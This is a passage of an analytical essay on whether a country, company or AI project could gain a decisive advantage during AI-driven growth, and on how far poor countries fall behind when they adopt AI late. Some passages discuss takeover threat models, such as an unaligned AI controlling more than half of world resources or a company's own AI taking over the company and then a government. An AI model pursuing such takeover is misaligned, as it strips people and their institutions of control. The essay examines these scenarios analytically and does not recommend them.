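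Hoarding fails if the ideas get out. Kokotajlo's third claim is that leaks and spying will not become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because technology advances that much faster, since the people and institutions involved will be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried by law to keep its early industrial technology at home, but failed when spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo attributes this failure to the fact that a whole economy leaks far more than one project does, and Britain's had decades to leak.

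A project can also give its ideas away by selling products that others can copy. Kokotajlo's fourth claim is that the pressure to earn money will not rise in step with the speed of progress either. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it. Investors or a government might fund a secretive project for about five years.

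In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", and one of them is a year ahead of the next. Spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months, but progress is then so fast that six months are worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. The upper figures would be enough, but they assume faster progress than the 10 to 100 times the old pace that Kokotajlo started from. At those speeds, six months are worth 5 to 50 years. They reach the required thirty only if progress is at least 60 times faster, which is in the upper half of Christiano's range.

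Rivals could also band together and refuse to share their discoveries with the leader. Kokotajlo replies that a coalition for AI research would be harder to hold together than a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and that a successful coalition would count as a single project anyway. The second reply concedes too much, because a project that included most of the world would hardly have taken the world over, as Kokotajlo partly admits. The account of how a leader keeps its head start is the weakest part of the case, and Kokotajlo later withdrew it.

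### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative, with "lightly held" conclusions. His main argument, which he calls the Superexponential Growth Argument, is that a larger economy will grow faster than a smaller one if machines that can do human work restore the old feedback loop between output and labour.

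To show the effect, Davidson gives every country the same hyperbolic growth curve and a different starting size, and at first rules out trade and copying between them:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the country's output at the start and *k* is a constant, the same for everybody. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. The denominator reaches zero at the date *T* = 1/(*kY*₀), when output would become infinite, and a larger *Y*₀ brings that date closer. Substituting *T* gives a simpler form:

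*Y*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (*k*(*T* − *t*))

A country's output depends only on the time left before its blow-up date, and is inversely proportional to it. If the larger country's blow-up date is *T* and the smaller country's is *L* years later, the smaller country's output at any time *t* is 1 ÷ (*k*(*T* + *L* − *t*)), which is exactly what the larger country produced *L* years earlier.

Suppose two countries start with 60% and 40% of output. Their blow-up dates are in the ratio 40 to 60. If *k* puts the leader's date at year 20, the follower's is year 30, and the follower is always ten years behind.

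| Year | Leader's next doubling takes | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 5 years | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 2.5 years | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 6 months | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |
| 19.9 | 18 days | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

By the last row, the follower has almost tripled its output but accounts for 1% of the total. The delay stays at ten years, while the number of times the leader's output doubles in that period rises from 0.6 at the start to 6.7 at the end.

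The follower in this example used the same methods as the leader from the first day and fell behind only because it was smaller. This is a problem for anyone who relies on strategy-stealing, since even instant copying doesn't protect a minority. It doesn't undermine Christiano's claim about *similarly sized* groups, because groups of equal size stay equal on this curve. And if humans start with 99% of the world's resources and pool them, this kind of growth strongly favours them. The danger begins when an unaligned AI, or whoever it works with, has more than half of the resources.

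The argument still holds if output stays finite, as real output must. In a footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson takes two countries on the same path, one with an economy 50% larger than the other's. At today's 3% growth, the larger one is 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up to a doubling every two years, those 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the follower's and its share is over 99%. In the 60:40 example, if growth stopped accelerating at a doubling every 18 months, the leader would reach that speed at about year 18, with a share of about 85%. Its share would pass 99% ten years later, as the follower reached the same speed.

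The table also shows that most of the change comes late. Three quarters of the way to the blow-up date, the follower still has a quarter of all output and can see where the curves are heading. To concentrate on the economics, Davidson deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. On these numbers, they would have both the motive and the means to do so for more than a decade.

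### Who could get past half

Davidson's curve treats each country as if it were on its own. But countries trade, and the size of a trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. So a leading country or bloc needs to start with more than half of the world's output. It can then refuse all trade without being outgrown, which puts it in a strong position to demand favourable terms.

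Davidson doubts that the United States could bargain its way up from a quarter of world output, since a country whose share would shrink towards nothing without trade has little to threaten with. He also notes that a century of American trade has not produced a majority. A lead in AI might produce one. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If AI also multiplied that ratio by eight, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce a little over 70% of the total. China, which now produces about 20%, would reach two thirds with the same multiplier. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

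The British precedent is fairly weak support for this view. Britain's rise took four centuries and began from almost nothing, and a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output would have to pull much further ahead of the rest of the world to repeat it. An eightfold gain is three doublings, so a country could achieve it with a three-year lead in an economy that doubles every year. Binder observes that a two-year lead at that rate means four times the production. If the rest of the world barely grew, that fourfold increase would raise the United States to about 57% of world output and China to half.

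Small changes in the assumptions would reverse this result. Yearly doubling requires a country to reinvest everything it produces. By Binder's estimate, an economy that reinvested half would double every 20 months, and a two-year head start would then multiply production by only 2.3, leaving the United States at 43%. Growth would also be slower in the early years, because few automated factories exist to build the others. Binder expects electricity generation, for example, to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

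Passing half of world output is not sufficient either, because no country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for computer chips runs through many countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, has learned over decades. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. In that case, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and would outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss.

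Fast growth makes recovery from such a sacrifice much quicker. An economy that has lost two thirds of its output needs about 1.6 doublings to recover, which would take 46 years at the recent American growth rate, 19 months if output doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week. Davidson thinks a government might well accept a short setback in exchange for lasting dominance. But the example depends on everybody losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of total output fell to a third of its output while the others fell only to half of theirs, the sacrifice would leave the two sides level instead of making the leader dominant.

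Potential members of a bloc have a further reason to hesitate, which Davidson illustrates with 100 people who each control 1% of output. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, until two people were left after seven rounds. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer that no majority ever form a bloc. Davidson lists four ways the objection could fail. Members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no later faction could use against them. AI might let them make binding promises never to split. Or the leader might be a single country, whose government could stop half of its economy from abandoning the other half.

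Davidson finds the answers about ideology and government the most convincing, though they apply to different candidates. A single government can hold its own country together, but no country produces half of world output yet. The United States and its allies together do, but they could split again, and would have only shared beliefs or promises to prevent it.

Davidson concludes, more hesitantly than the argument's reputation suggests, that the country leading in AI probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson finds it unclear whether any country would make that effort. The spread of technology is the objection Davidson takes most seriously, and it makes Davidson "pretty unsure" whether the United States or a bloc around it could pass 90% of world output.

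### One company against the world

Davidson thinks it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could gain a decisive lead. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research first and then buying up most of the world's computing power, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging its competitors. It would then control practically all of the world's cognitive work. But it would still lack factories, machines and vehicles, and it would have to acquire more of them than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up.

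The company could not simply buy the world's productive capital, which Davidson estimates at $400 trillion, or four times the world's yearly output of about $100 trillion. It would need capital that copies itself. If it starts with $1 trillion, which Davidson considers generous, and its capital doubles every month, it has $256 trillion after eight months and $512 trillion after nine, or about 56% of a world total of $912 trillion.

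The result is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AI became able to do all human work. At that rate the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a percent of the total, and would need its monopoly to last for more than eight years. Even a company that started with $10 trillion would need its capital to double about every seven weeks.

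In the 2014 reading group, Christiano made a related calculation about a team with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano also thought that if a company did come to dominate the economy, governments would be more likely to seize its assets than it would be to seize theirs. He saw more danger in a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research quickly went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company's share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01% to 90% without the company building anything new.

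Davidson, too, expects governments to have strong security reasons to step in. But a company would be better coordinated than a country and could more easily avoid trades that helped its rivals catch up. Davidson later added a note to the essay that somewhat strengthens the case. The calculation had used the growth rate expected when AI first matches human workers, but the company would be using whatever AI existed after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own programs. Such AI would be far more capable and might make capital double much faster. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, however, Davidson still thought it hard to know whether doubling times would fall below three months that soon.

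## The view that leads shrink as everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead of a few months requires a project to keep its lead for several years while the whole world speeds up. In 2019 he thought a project could do this by hoarding its discoveries. Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew that part of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), and in the comments described the result as "something close to the opposite conclusion". He now thought that if many projects contribute to progress, acceleration itself shrinks any one project's lead.

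### Ahead in ideas, ahead in time

A project's lead over a rival can be measured in ideas, by counting the discoveries the project can use and the rival can't. It can also be measured in time, by how long the rival will need to reach the number of ideas the project has today. The 2019 argument showed that hoarding widens the lead in ideas, but only assumed that the lead in time would not shrink.

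Kokotajlo explains the difference with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on a motorway ramp. Suppose each car speeds up by 3 metres per second every second, and the second car sets off three seconds after the first. The first car is 13.5 metres ahead when the second one starts, and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. But the second car still passes every point on the ramp three seconds after the first. The cars stand for projects that hoard everything they discover. Each project uses its own ideas to find more, so the leader's lead in ideas keeps growing while its lead in time stays the same.

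Real projects get most of their ideas from elsewhere. Kokotajlo supposes that 90% of the leading project's new ideas are public discoveries, which its rivals can also use, and 10% are its own. This is like two cars in a strong wind that supplies 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second just as hard. If the cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres apart, the second is three seconds behind. If the wind alone brings both up to 30 metres per second, they are still 30 metres apart, but the gap is down to one second. The first car's engine may add a few metres, but most of the lead in time is gone.

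The same thing happens with ideas. Say a project has 100 private ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains access to 100 new ideas a year, nearly all of them public. The project is one year ahead. If the whole world then makes discoveries ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the project's 100 private ideas keep it only five weeks ahead. It would need 1,000 private ideas to stay a year ahead.

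At 100 ideas a year, a three-year lead is 300 ideas. If the pace rises tenfold, a three-year lead becomes 3,000 ideas, as many as a thirty-year lead at the old pace. Kokotajlo concluded that, for a project responsible for only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead during the acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

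Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive at 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, and that leads of this length are fairly common now and could well exist in AI research. But he no longer saw a reasonable chance that the frontrunner would still have such a lead a few years later. Lobbying for rules that slow competitors down and attracting talented people and investors would still help the frontrunner, but these advantages would have to be very strong to outweigh the general speed-up. He thought a single corporation would probably be an exception if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of the acceleration.

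One reader asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The question matters because in his argument the lead a project *needs* also gets shorter as progress speeds up. In the example above, a thirty-year lead at the old pace is 3,000 ideas, and so is a three-year lead at ten times the pace. A project with 300 private ideas has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the speed-up. The correction therefore removes the reason for thinking that acceleration alone would turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one, but it doesn't make leaders any weaker than they were.

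### What a hoarder gives up

Christiano had already made a different objection to the hoarding argument in the comments on Kokotajlo's original post. In Kokotajlo's model, projects use only public ideas and their own, but Christiano pointed out that most also pay to use other people's private ideas. Projects also need computers, energy and data, which Christiano thought mattered more to AI progress than the insights of a few gifted researchers. A project that refuses to sell its discoveries has less money for all of this than a competitor that sells, so it may fall behind even if it is better at research.

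In Christiano's view, AI projects could ignore the problem in 2019 because they made little of value and so lost little by not trading. Once their technology was worth a great deal, projects that sold it would progress much faster than projects that used it only in house. This would hold even if every idea were public, because a project would still have to buy physical equipment from the rest of the economy.

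The argument does not apply to a project that is already a large part of the world economy, but Christiano would call a group that rich a coalition of states rather than a project. If computers took up a large share of the world's spending, a group would need a large share of that spending to own more of them than everyone else combined. Another commenter noted that a project with a budget of a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had started with an even smaller fraction of Mexico's income and population and ruled the country three years later, though he admitted that he had not looked up the figures. The comparison is also limited because Cortés did not gain power through economic growth.

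*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes a concession from Christiano that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods if growth accelerated. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagreed mainly about companies. Kokotajlo later suggested that they had been talking past each other, because he had imagined a company taking over the American government, not fighting it. The company would do this through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology, and probably after its own AI had taken over the company. Christiano's concession is substantial for the strategy-stealing argument, because an unaligned AI that controlled a major power would have the computers, factories and tax revenue that Christiano says a secretive company lacks.

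They also disagreed about who would lose more secrets. Kokotajlo thought that a whole economy leaks more than one company does, so he expected a hoarder to take ideas from its rivals without giving any back. Christiano doubted that secrecy had often been worth giving up trade, and found it odd to expect AI to change this if, as Kokotajlo argued, spying would speed up less than everything else. Kokotajlo answered that each successful theft would be worth far more than before, even if thefts became only a little more common.

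### How a hoarder could pay its way

Kokotajlo's point that investors can support a secretive project for years still holds. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has taken a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, an AI company led by Ilya Sutskever that had no product at the time. Safe Superintelligence expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion in total and suggested that its first product might be close.

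Investors will evidently pay for a project that sells nothing, but $7 billion is less than 0.01% of annual world output. Today's economy also takes a generation to double, so investors lose little relative wealth by waiting a few years. Wei Dai raised this problem in the 2019 comments. Dai expected at least a tenth of all output to go into AI research if AI were making the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, and didn't see how even Google could spend that much without earning something back soon.

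Kokotajlo came to accept that leads shrink as everyone speeds up. In a boom, whoever could afford the leading project one year would soon be poor relative to others. If output doubled every year, a fortune that didn't grow would fall to an eighth of its relative size in three years. A project that kept its knowledge to itself might still know more than anyone else, but its lead would shrink along with its funding. This is a little too pessimistic about investors, who could put the rest of their money into companies that grow with the boom. But they would still have to give more money each year to a project that returned nothing, while other companies offered extraordinary returns.

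A government would have an easier time, because it could tax the booming economy and spend the revenue on a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the economy. Competitors couldn't easily outspend the project, since their taxes would help fund it. Kokotajlo offered this as another way his scenario could happen, and it seems to be his best reply. But it works only for a state with a large economy to tax, so it falls within what Christiano had conceded.

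Dai suggested to Kokotajlo that companies could protect a discovery better by selling its use and keeping the method secret. Google earns money from search without publishing its algorithms, and an AI company could sell answers without selling the model. That would remove most of the financial penalty for secrecy. But it's hard to sell something useful without revealing anything about it. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, written for Forethought, Davidson observes that other countries can train their own models on the output of any AI they can buy access to, and can take apart any chip, phone or robot that reaches them. He thinks even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing that performance improved with more computing per answer, made similar systems much easier to build.

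A leader that sells access also doesn't have to lose share. Christiano remarked that if a project's technology made it much more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this because a company that successful would attract attention, and then governments would nationalise or tax it, or competitors would copy it. In both accounts, customers get to use the technology early, but who ends up with the wealth depends on the price they pay.

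### Factories in other countries

Davidson expects technology to spread even if the leading country has AI that nobody else can match. In his example, the United States leads, and its AI systems can do an enormous amount of thinking. But to turn designs into robots and machines, they need factories, raw materials and, at first, human workers, most of which are in other countries. American AI companies could therefore earn far more by selling their services worldwide than by selling only at home, and they would compete fiercely to do so.

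In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use the machines in existing German factories to build better robots. If several American companies offer the service, competition may push down its price until the German firms keep most of the gains. A single American company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains. Either way, the robots are made in Germany and go on to build more robots there, so each new generation starts out spread across the world in much the same way as the last. By then it is hard to see how the leading country could keep the new technology at home.

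The United States could forbid the sales, but that would cost its AI companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. It would also make the country poorer in absolute terms, in return for a larger share of a smaller world economy. Davidson doubts that a country with many competing companies and a public that values prosperity would readily accept this exchange, though a small group that had seized power might.

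Davidson himself acknowledges that a country could have the robots on its soil without owning them. American companies might collect most of the profits, use them to buy up the world's factories, and instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy the technology. In the comments on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo compares this with the factories, mines and railways that European colonisers built in Africa, America and India, often through more or less peaceful trade. The local people had modern industry around them, but the colonisers still ended up in control. Davidson calls the analogy chilling, but answers that Germany could tax what American companies produced there.

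Suppliers also have some bargaining power. A company with the best AI would still want help from ASML, which makes the machines used to produce chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought the AI company could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it, bribing its staff or paying its suppliers to switch customers. Davidson replied that much of what ASML knows is in its employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection, and that its factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. Replacing ASML would take months, which might be most of the lead.

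Short leads therefore help suppliers, because ASML can hold out for six months but not for five years. For this reason, Davidson found Kokotajlo's suggestion that the leader might sabotage everyone else's AI projects the most convincing, since suppliers would then have no runner-up to wait for. If such sabotage is easy, the spread of factories around the world protects followers much less than Davidson's main argument implies.

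### Whether the follower's loss shrinks too

The speed-up that shortens the lead in time also shortens the doubling time, so the delay may contain as many doublings as before, and followers may be no better off. In the earlier example, 1,000 ideas are public at the start, the leader has 100 more, and the rival has only the public ones. After the speed-up, each public idea leads to ten times as many new ones per year as before.

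| Moment | Rival's ideas | Leader's ideas | New public ideas a year | Lead in time | Rival's ideas, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 1 year | 91% |
| Just after it | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 5 weeks | 91% |
| Later, if the leader adds nothing to its hoard | 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,000 | 4 days | 99% |
| Later, if a tenth of the leader's new ideas are private | 10,000 | 11,100 | 10,000 | 6 weeks | 90% |

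The speed-up cuts the lead from a year to five weeks, but the rival still has 91% of the leader's ideas. The public stock's doubling time also falls tenfold, from about seven years to about eight months, so the lead is still about 0.14 doublings. The rival gains only if public ideas accumulate faster than the leader's private ones. If the leader continues to keep a tenth of its new ideas private, the rival is no better off than at the start, even though the lead in time is still far below a year.

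These rows leave out a feature of Kokotajlo's model, in which a project makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it can use. A leader with a larger hoard then adds to it faster. Suppose the leader makes *a* private discoveries a year for each idea it can use, and the rest of the world publishes *b* for each public idea. The ratio *r* of the leader's ideas to the public stock changes at the rate

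d*r*/d*t* = *b* − (*b* − *a*)*r*

and, if *a* is less than *b*, it settles at *b*/(*b* − *a*). A leader that starts out making 10% of all discoveries leaves rivals who depend on public ideas with 89% of its level. One that starts with 30% leaves them with 57%, and one that starts with 40% leaves them with a third. From 50% upwards the ratio never settles, and the rivals' relative position falls towards nothing. Here *a* and *b* could both rise a hundredfold without changing any of these percentages. What matters is how much of the world's research the leader does and keeps to itself.

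On this arithmetic, Kokotajlo's exception for a company with 30% of the research is not unreasonable. If output rises in proportion to ideas, its rivals would end up 0.8 doublings behind, compared with 1 to 1.5 doublings for a thirty-year lead at the ordinary pace of growth. But real rivals would keep private ideas, which the model leaves out. For a company with 10% of the research, the model supports the view that leads shrink in the sense that matters, because the company's rivals never fall more than about 11% behind unless they start further back.

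In an intelligence explosion, even a short lead could span many doublings. In his 2025 exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson considered an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write. He estimated that a project six months behind would have about a millionth of the leader's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). That gap is 20 doublings, or one every nine days. If leaks and imitation cut the lead from six months to one, the follower would still have only about a tenth of the leader's effective compute. To have at least half, it could be no more than nine days behind.

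However, effective compute isn't the same as influence, and Davidson described a millionfold increase in much less dramatic terms. He thought it might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are much cleverer, perhaps by twice the difference between a top expert and a median one. Physical output would grow far more slowly. If it doubled once a year, as Davidson expected soon after AI could do all human work, a follower six months behind would still have 71% of the leader's output. Since six months is 20 doublings of effective compute but only half a doubling of physical output, the follower's loss of influence depends on how quickly the leader can turn better AI into factories, weapons or political control.

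## The view that followers lose a fixed fraction and then keep pace

A country can have access to the best AI in the world and still lack the machines needed to turn it into output. Latham-Proença, whose general rule for the gap between a prompt and a late adopter appears above, built a model in August 2026 to work out how much poor countries lose as a result. In the model, followers know what the leaders are doing and nobody stops them from copying it. They copy late because the machines don't yet pay for themselves at local wages and prices. During the delay they lose a large part of the position they would have had, and after that they keep pace.

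### An economy as a list of tasks

Production in the model requires a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing a tax return. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever costs less. As machines get cheaper they take over one task after another, starting with those that are easiest to automate. If machines do a share *f* of the tasks, *K* is the stock of machines and *H* is the amount of human work, output is

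*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*H*/(1 − *f*))^(1 − *f*)

The machines spread out over their share of the tasks and people over the rest. Every task is necessary, so extra machines are of limited use without extra people. Doubling the number of machines raises output by 32% when they do 40% of the tasks, and by 87% when they do 90%. Once they do everything, twice as many machines produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Such an economy's annual growth rate is the share of output it invests times its output per unit of machinery, minus the depreciation rate. It can keep growing at that rate until it runs short of land, energy or raw materials.

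### Where a fixed delay comes from

Suppose the cost of doing a task by machine halves every *h* years in all countries. This cost is always higher in a poor country, because borrowing is expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce. Labour is also cheaper there, so a machine has to cost less before it is worth buying.

Say that, taking both effects together, machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in the poor country as in the rich one. On the day a machine first matches the cost of a worker in the rich country, it still costs ten times as much as a worker in the poor country. Its cost has to fall tenfold, which takes log₂ 10, or 3.3, halvings. If each halving takes three years, the poor country automates the task about ten years late. In general,

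*L* = *h* × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The poor country automates each task, easy or hard, ten years after the rich country does, so it follows the same path of automation.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the post that the technical note accompanies, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. With a three-year halving time, that difference in wages would by itself cause a delay of 15 years. But wages overstate the disadvantage. As Latham-Proença notes, a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns but also handles fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs by much less.

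The delay grows with the logarithm of the cost disadvantage, so each doubling of the disadvantage adds only one halving time to the delay, and a country with no disadvantage has no delay. The model is therefore of little use for rivals with similar wages and interest rates, whose delays come from secrecy or the time needed to understand someone else's method. It can describe a rival that has to pay more for its machines. For example, if export controls doubled the price, a rich rival would automate three years late.

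Coefficient Giving lists four causes of delay, and three fit the formula: expensive machines and credit, low wages, and a shortage of things machines need, such as reliable power. The fourth is that poor countries do more physical work, whereas AI is currently better at cognitive work. This changes the mix of tasks and is outside the model. World Bank figures in IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) suggest it matters. Generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. The gap is much smaller for jobs where AI could make workers noticeably more productive (18.7% against 16.2%), so poor countries may fall behind less at first if AI mostly assists workers.

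### The central case

The main scenario assumes a 15-year transition, a ten-year delay and final growth of 18% a year. None of these numbers has a strong empirical basis, as the note acknowledges. The 15 years are a guess that allows a few years for software and research, and about another decade for power stations, factories, regulation and reorganising firms.

The ten-year delay comes mainly from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which estimated how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. Slow adopters got recent digital technologies six to eight years after fast ones, and Latham-Proença adds a few years because poor countries also use a new technology less intensively once they have it. Latham-Proença offers the cost formula as a cross-check, since a tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time also give ten years. This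 is weak support because Latham-Proença has no direct estimate of the disadvantage, and earlier in the note gets the tenfold figure by working backwards from the ten-year delay.

The 18% growth rate comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which simulates an economy in which machines come to do all human work. Each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 10% of capital wears out annually. Households respond to the high returns by investing 56% of output, so capital grows at 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18, or 18% a year. If they invested only 25%, it would grow at 2.5%. Growth therefore depends heavily on people's willingness to save, as well as on what the machines can do. Korinek and Suh also show that growth could eventually stop if the economy depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals.

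### What the factor of five compares

In the main scenario, the late adopter ends up lacking ten years of a boost worth 16 percentage points a year, so by the general rule

prompt adopter's income ÷ late adopter's income = *e*^(0.16 × 10) = *e*^1.6 = 4.95

Dividing 1.6 by ln 2 gives 2.3, so the late adopter is 2.3 doublings behind. The doubling time gives the same result. At 18% a year, compounded continuously, income doubles every 3.9 years, or 2.6 times in ten years. The 2% growth that leading economies would have had anyway accounts for 0.3 of those doublings, leaving 2.3 extra.

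This ratio compares the same poor country's income with and without the delay. It does not measure the gap between rich and poor countries, which is already large and has other causes. The "country" is a composite of all low- and middle-income countries outside China, with 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200. By the note's equations, 25 years after the acceleration begins, average income would be about $108,000 with prompt adoption, $22,000 with the ten-year delay, and $7,800 with no boost from AI. The late adopter would therefore be almost three times as rich as it would have been without AI.

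Poor countries that adopt late still lose most of their share of the world economy. They now produce about a fifth of world output. If everyone else followed the leaders' path and all populations grew equally fast, the poor countries' share after 25 years would be about 23% if they adopted promptly, but less than 6% if they adopted after the delay.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

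To allow for partial automation, the calculator adds 5% for depreciation to the starting and final growth rates, giving 7% and 23%. It then assumes that growth plus depreciation is multiplied by about 1.13 for each additional tenth of people's present work that machines take over. Automating half of the work brings the total to 12.7%, or 7.7% after subtracting depreciation. The task model does not strictly imply this curve, which Latham-Proença chose because it is simple and transparent.

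The table shows how many times richer the prompt adopter is than the late one when both have completed the transition.

| Present human work automated | Final growth | 5 years late | 10 years late | 20 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 7.7% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Three quarters | 12.1% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| All | 18% | 2.2 | 4.95 | 24.5 |
| All, with a higher final rate | 30% | 4.1 | 16 | 270 |

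The delay matters as much as the boost because the result depends on their product. In the central case, each year cut from the delay raises the follower's eventual income by 17%. Latham-Proença takes delays of 15 and 20 years seriously, but the note's sensitivity figures understate their harm because they count welfare losses over only the first 25 years. Over that period, a 20-year delay is only 23% worse than a ten-year one. But a follower with a 20-year delay has barely begun to accelerate by year 25, and the gap keeps widening until year 35.

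Partial automation might shrink the gap by less than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes the GATE model, in which the world economy grows by 12% a year when machines do 40% of tasks. Latham-Proença's curve gives 6.3% at 40%, but it counts only the work that people do now, so the comparison is not exact.

The delay would matter far less if growth were much slower. With the 4 to 5% growth that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, a prompt adopter would end up only 22 to 35% richer than one that was ten years late. Proenca (2026), the same author writing under a shorter name, replies in the follow-up *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* that catching up would still be enormously important. That is reasonable as a claim about the welfare of billions of people, but the loss of relative position would be modest.

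### Followers that never finish

Commenting on a draft of the August post, Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected that many followers in history never completed the leader's curve, even after a delay. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Much of the world still doesn't make full use of electricity or computers. The few countries that did catch up began by exporting goods made with cheap labour and reinvested the earnings in machines. Andersen suspects that AI could close this route by automating the low-wage work.

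The post concedes that it is "probably too optimistic" to assume that every country ends up equally automated, because poor infrastructure, conflict or weak institutions could leave a country permanently less automated or growing more slowly. The post adds that allowing for this would only strengthen its main point, that helping poor countries catch up is extremely valuable. That is true, but such differences would also undermine the claim that followers eventually keep pace. On the calculator's curve, even a country that stopped at 90% automation would lose half of its remaining relative position every 27 years.

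Recent research gives Andersen some support. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) find that technology can spread widely without productivity converging. They argue that whether poor countries catch up depends more on how well they can use new knowledge than on whether they can get AI. Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimated how much labour cost AI saves in different countries, based on records of how people use Anthropic's models. In developing economies, nearly all of the value came from a small group of professional occupations. Such groups may well grow, and the records go back only to January 2025. But a country where a few professionals use AI heavily has not yet begun the kind of automation the model describes.

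### Exports and the cost of capital

The model leaves out trade, which could help followers if booming economies bought more from them. Coefficient Giving accepts that this would happen but expects the effect to be small. Robots would make manufacturing more competitive in the leading economies, so Ethiopia's clothing industry, for example, would be no more viable than it is now. The main exports to benefit would be tourism and raw materials, especially those used to build or power machines.

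The follow-up is more pessimistic. Proenca argues that exports earn the foreign currency poor countries use to buy equipment, and expose their firms to demanding customers who push them to improve. If exports became harder to sell, both benefits would shrink. Investors would also move their money to the fast-growing economies, and borrowing would become more expensive everywhere else. Poor countries could then be too poor to buy the machines that would make them richer. Proenca describes this poverty trap as close to the worst case, but believes countries could escape it through policies that help local firms acquire machines.

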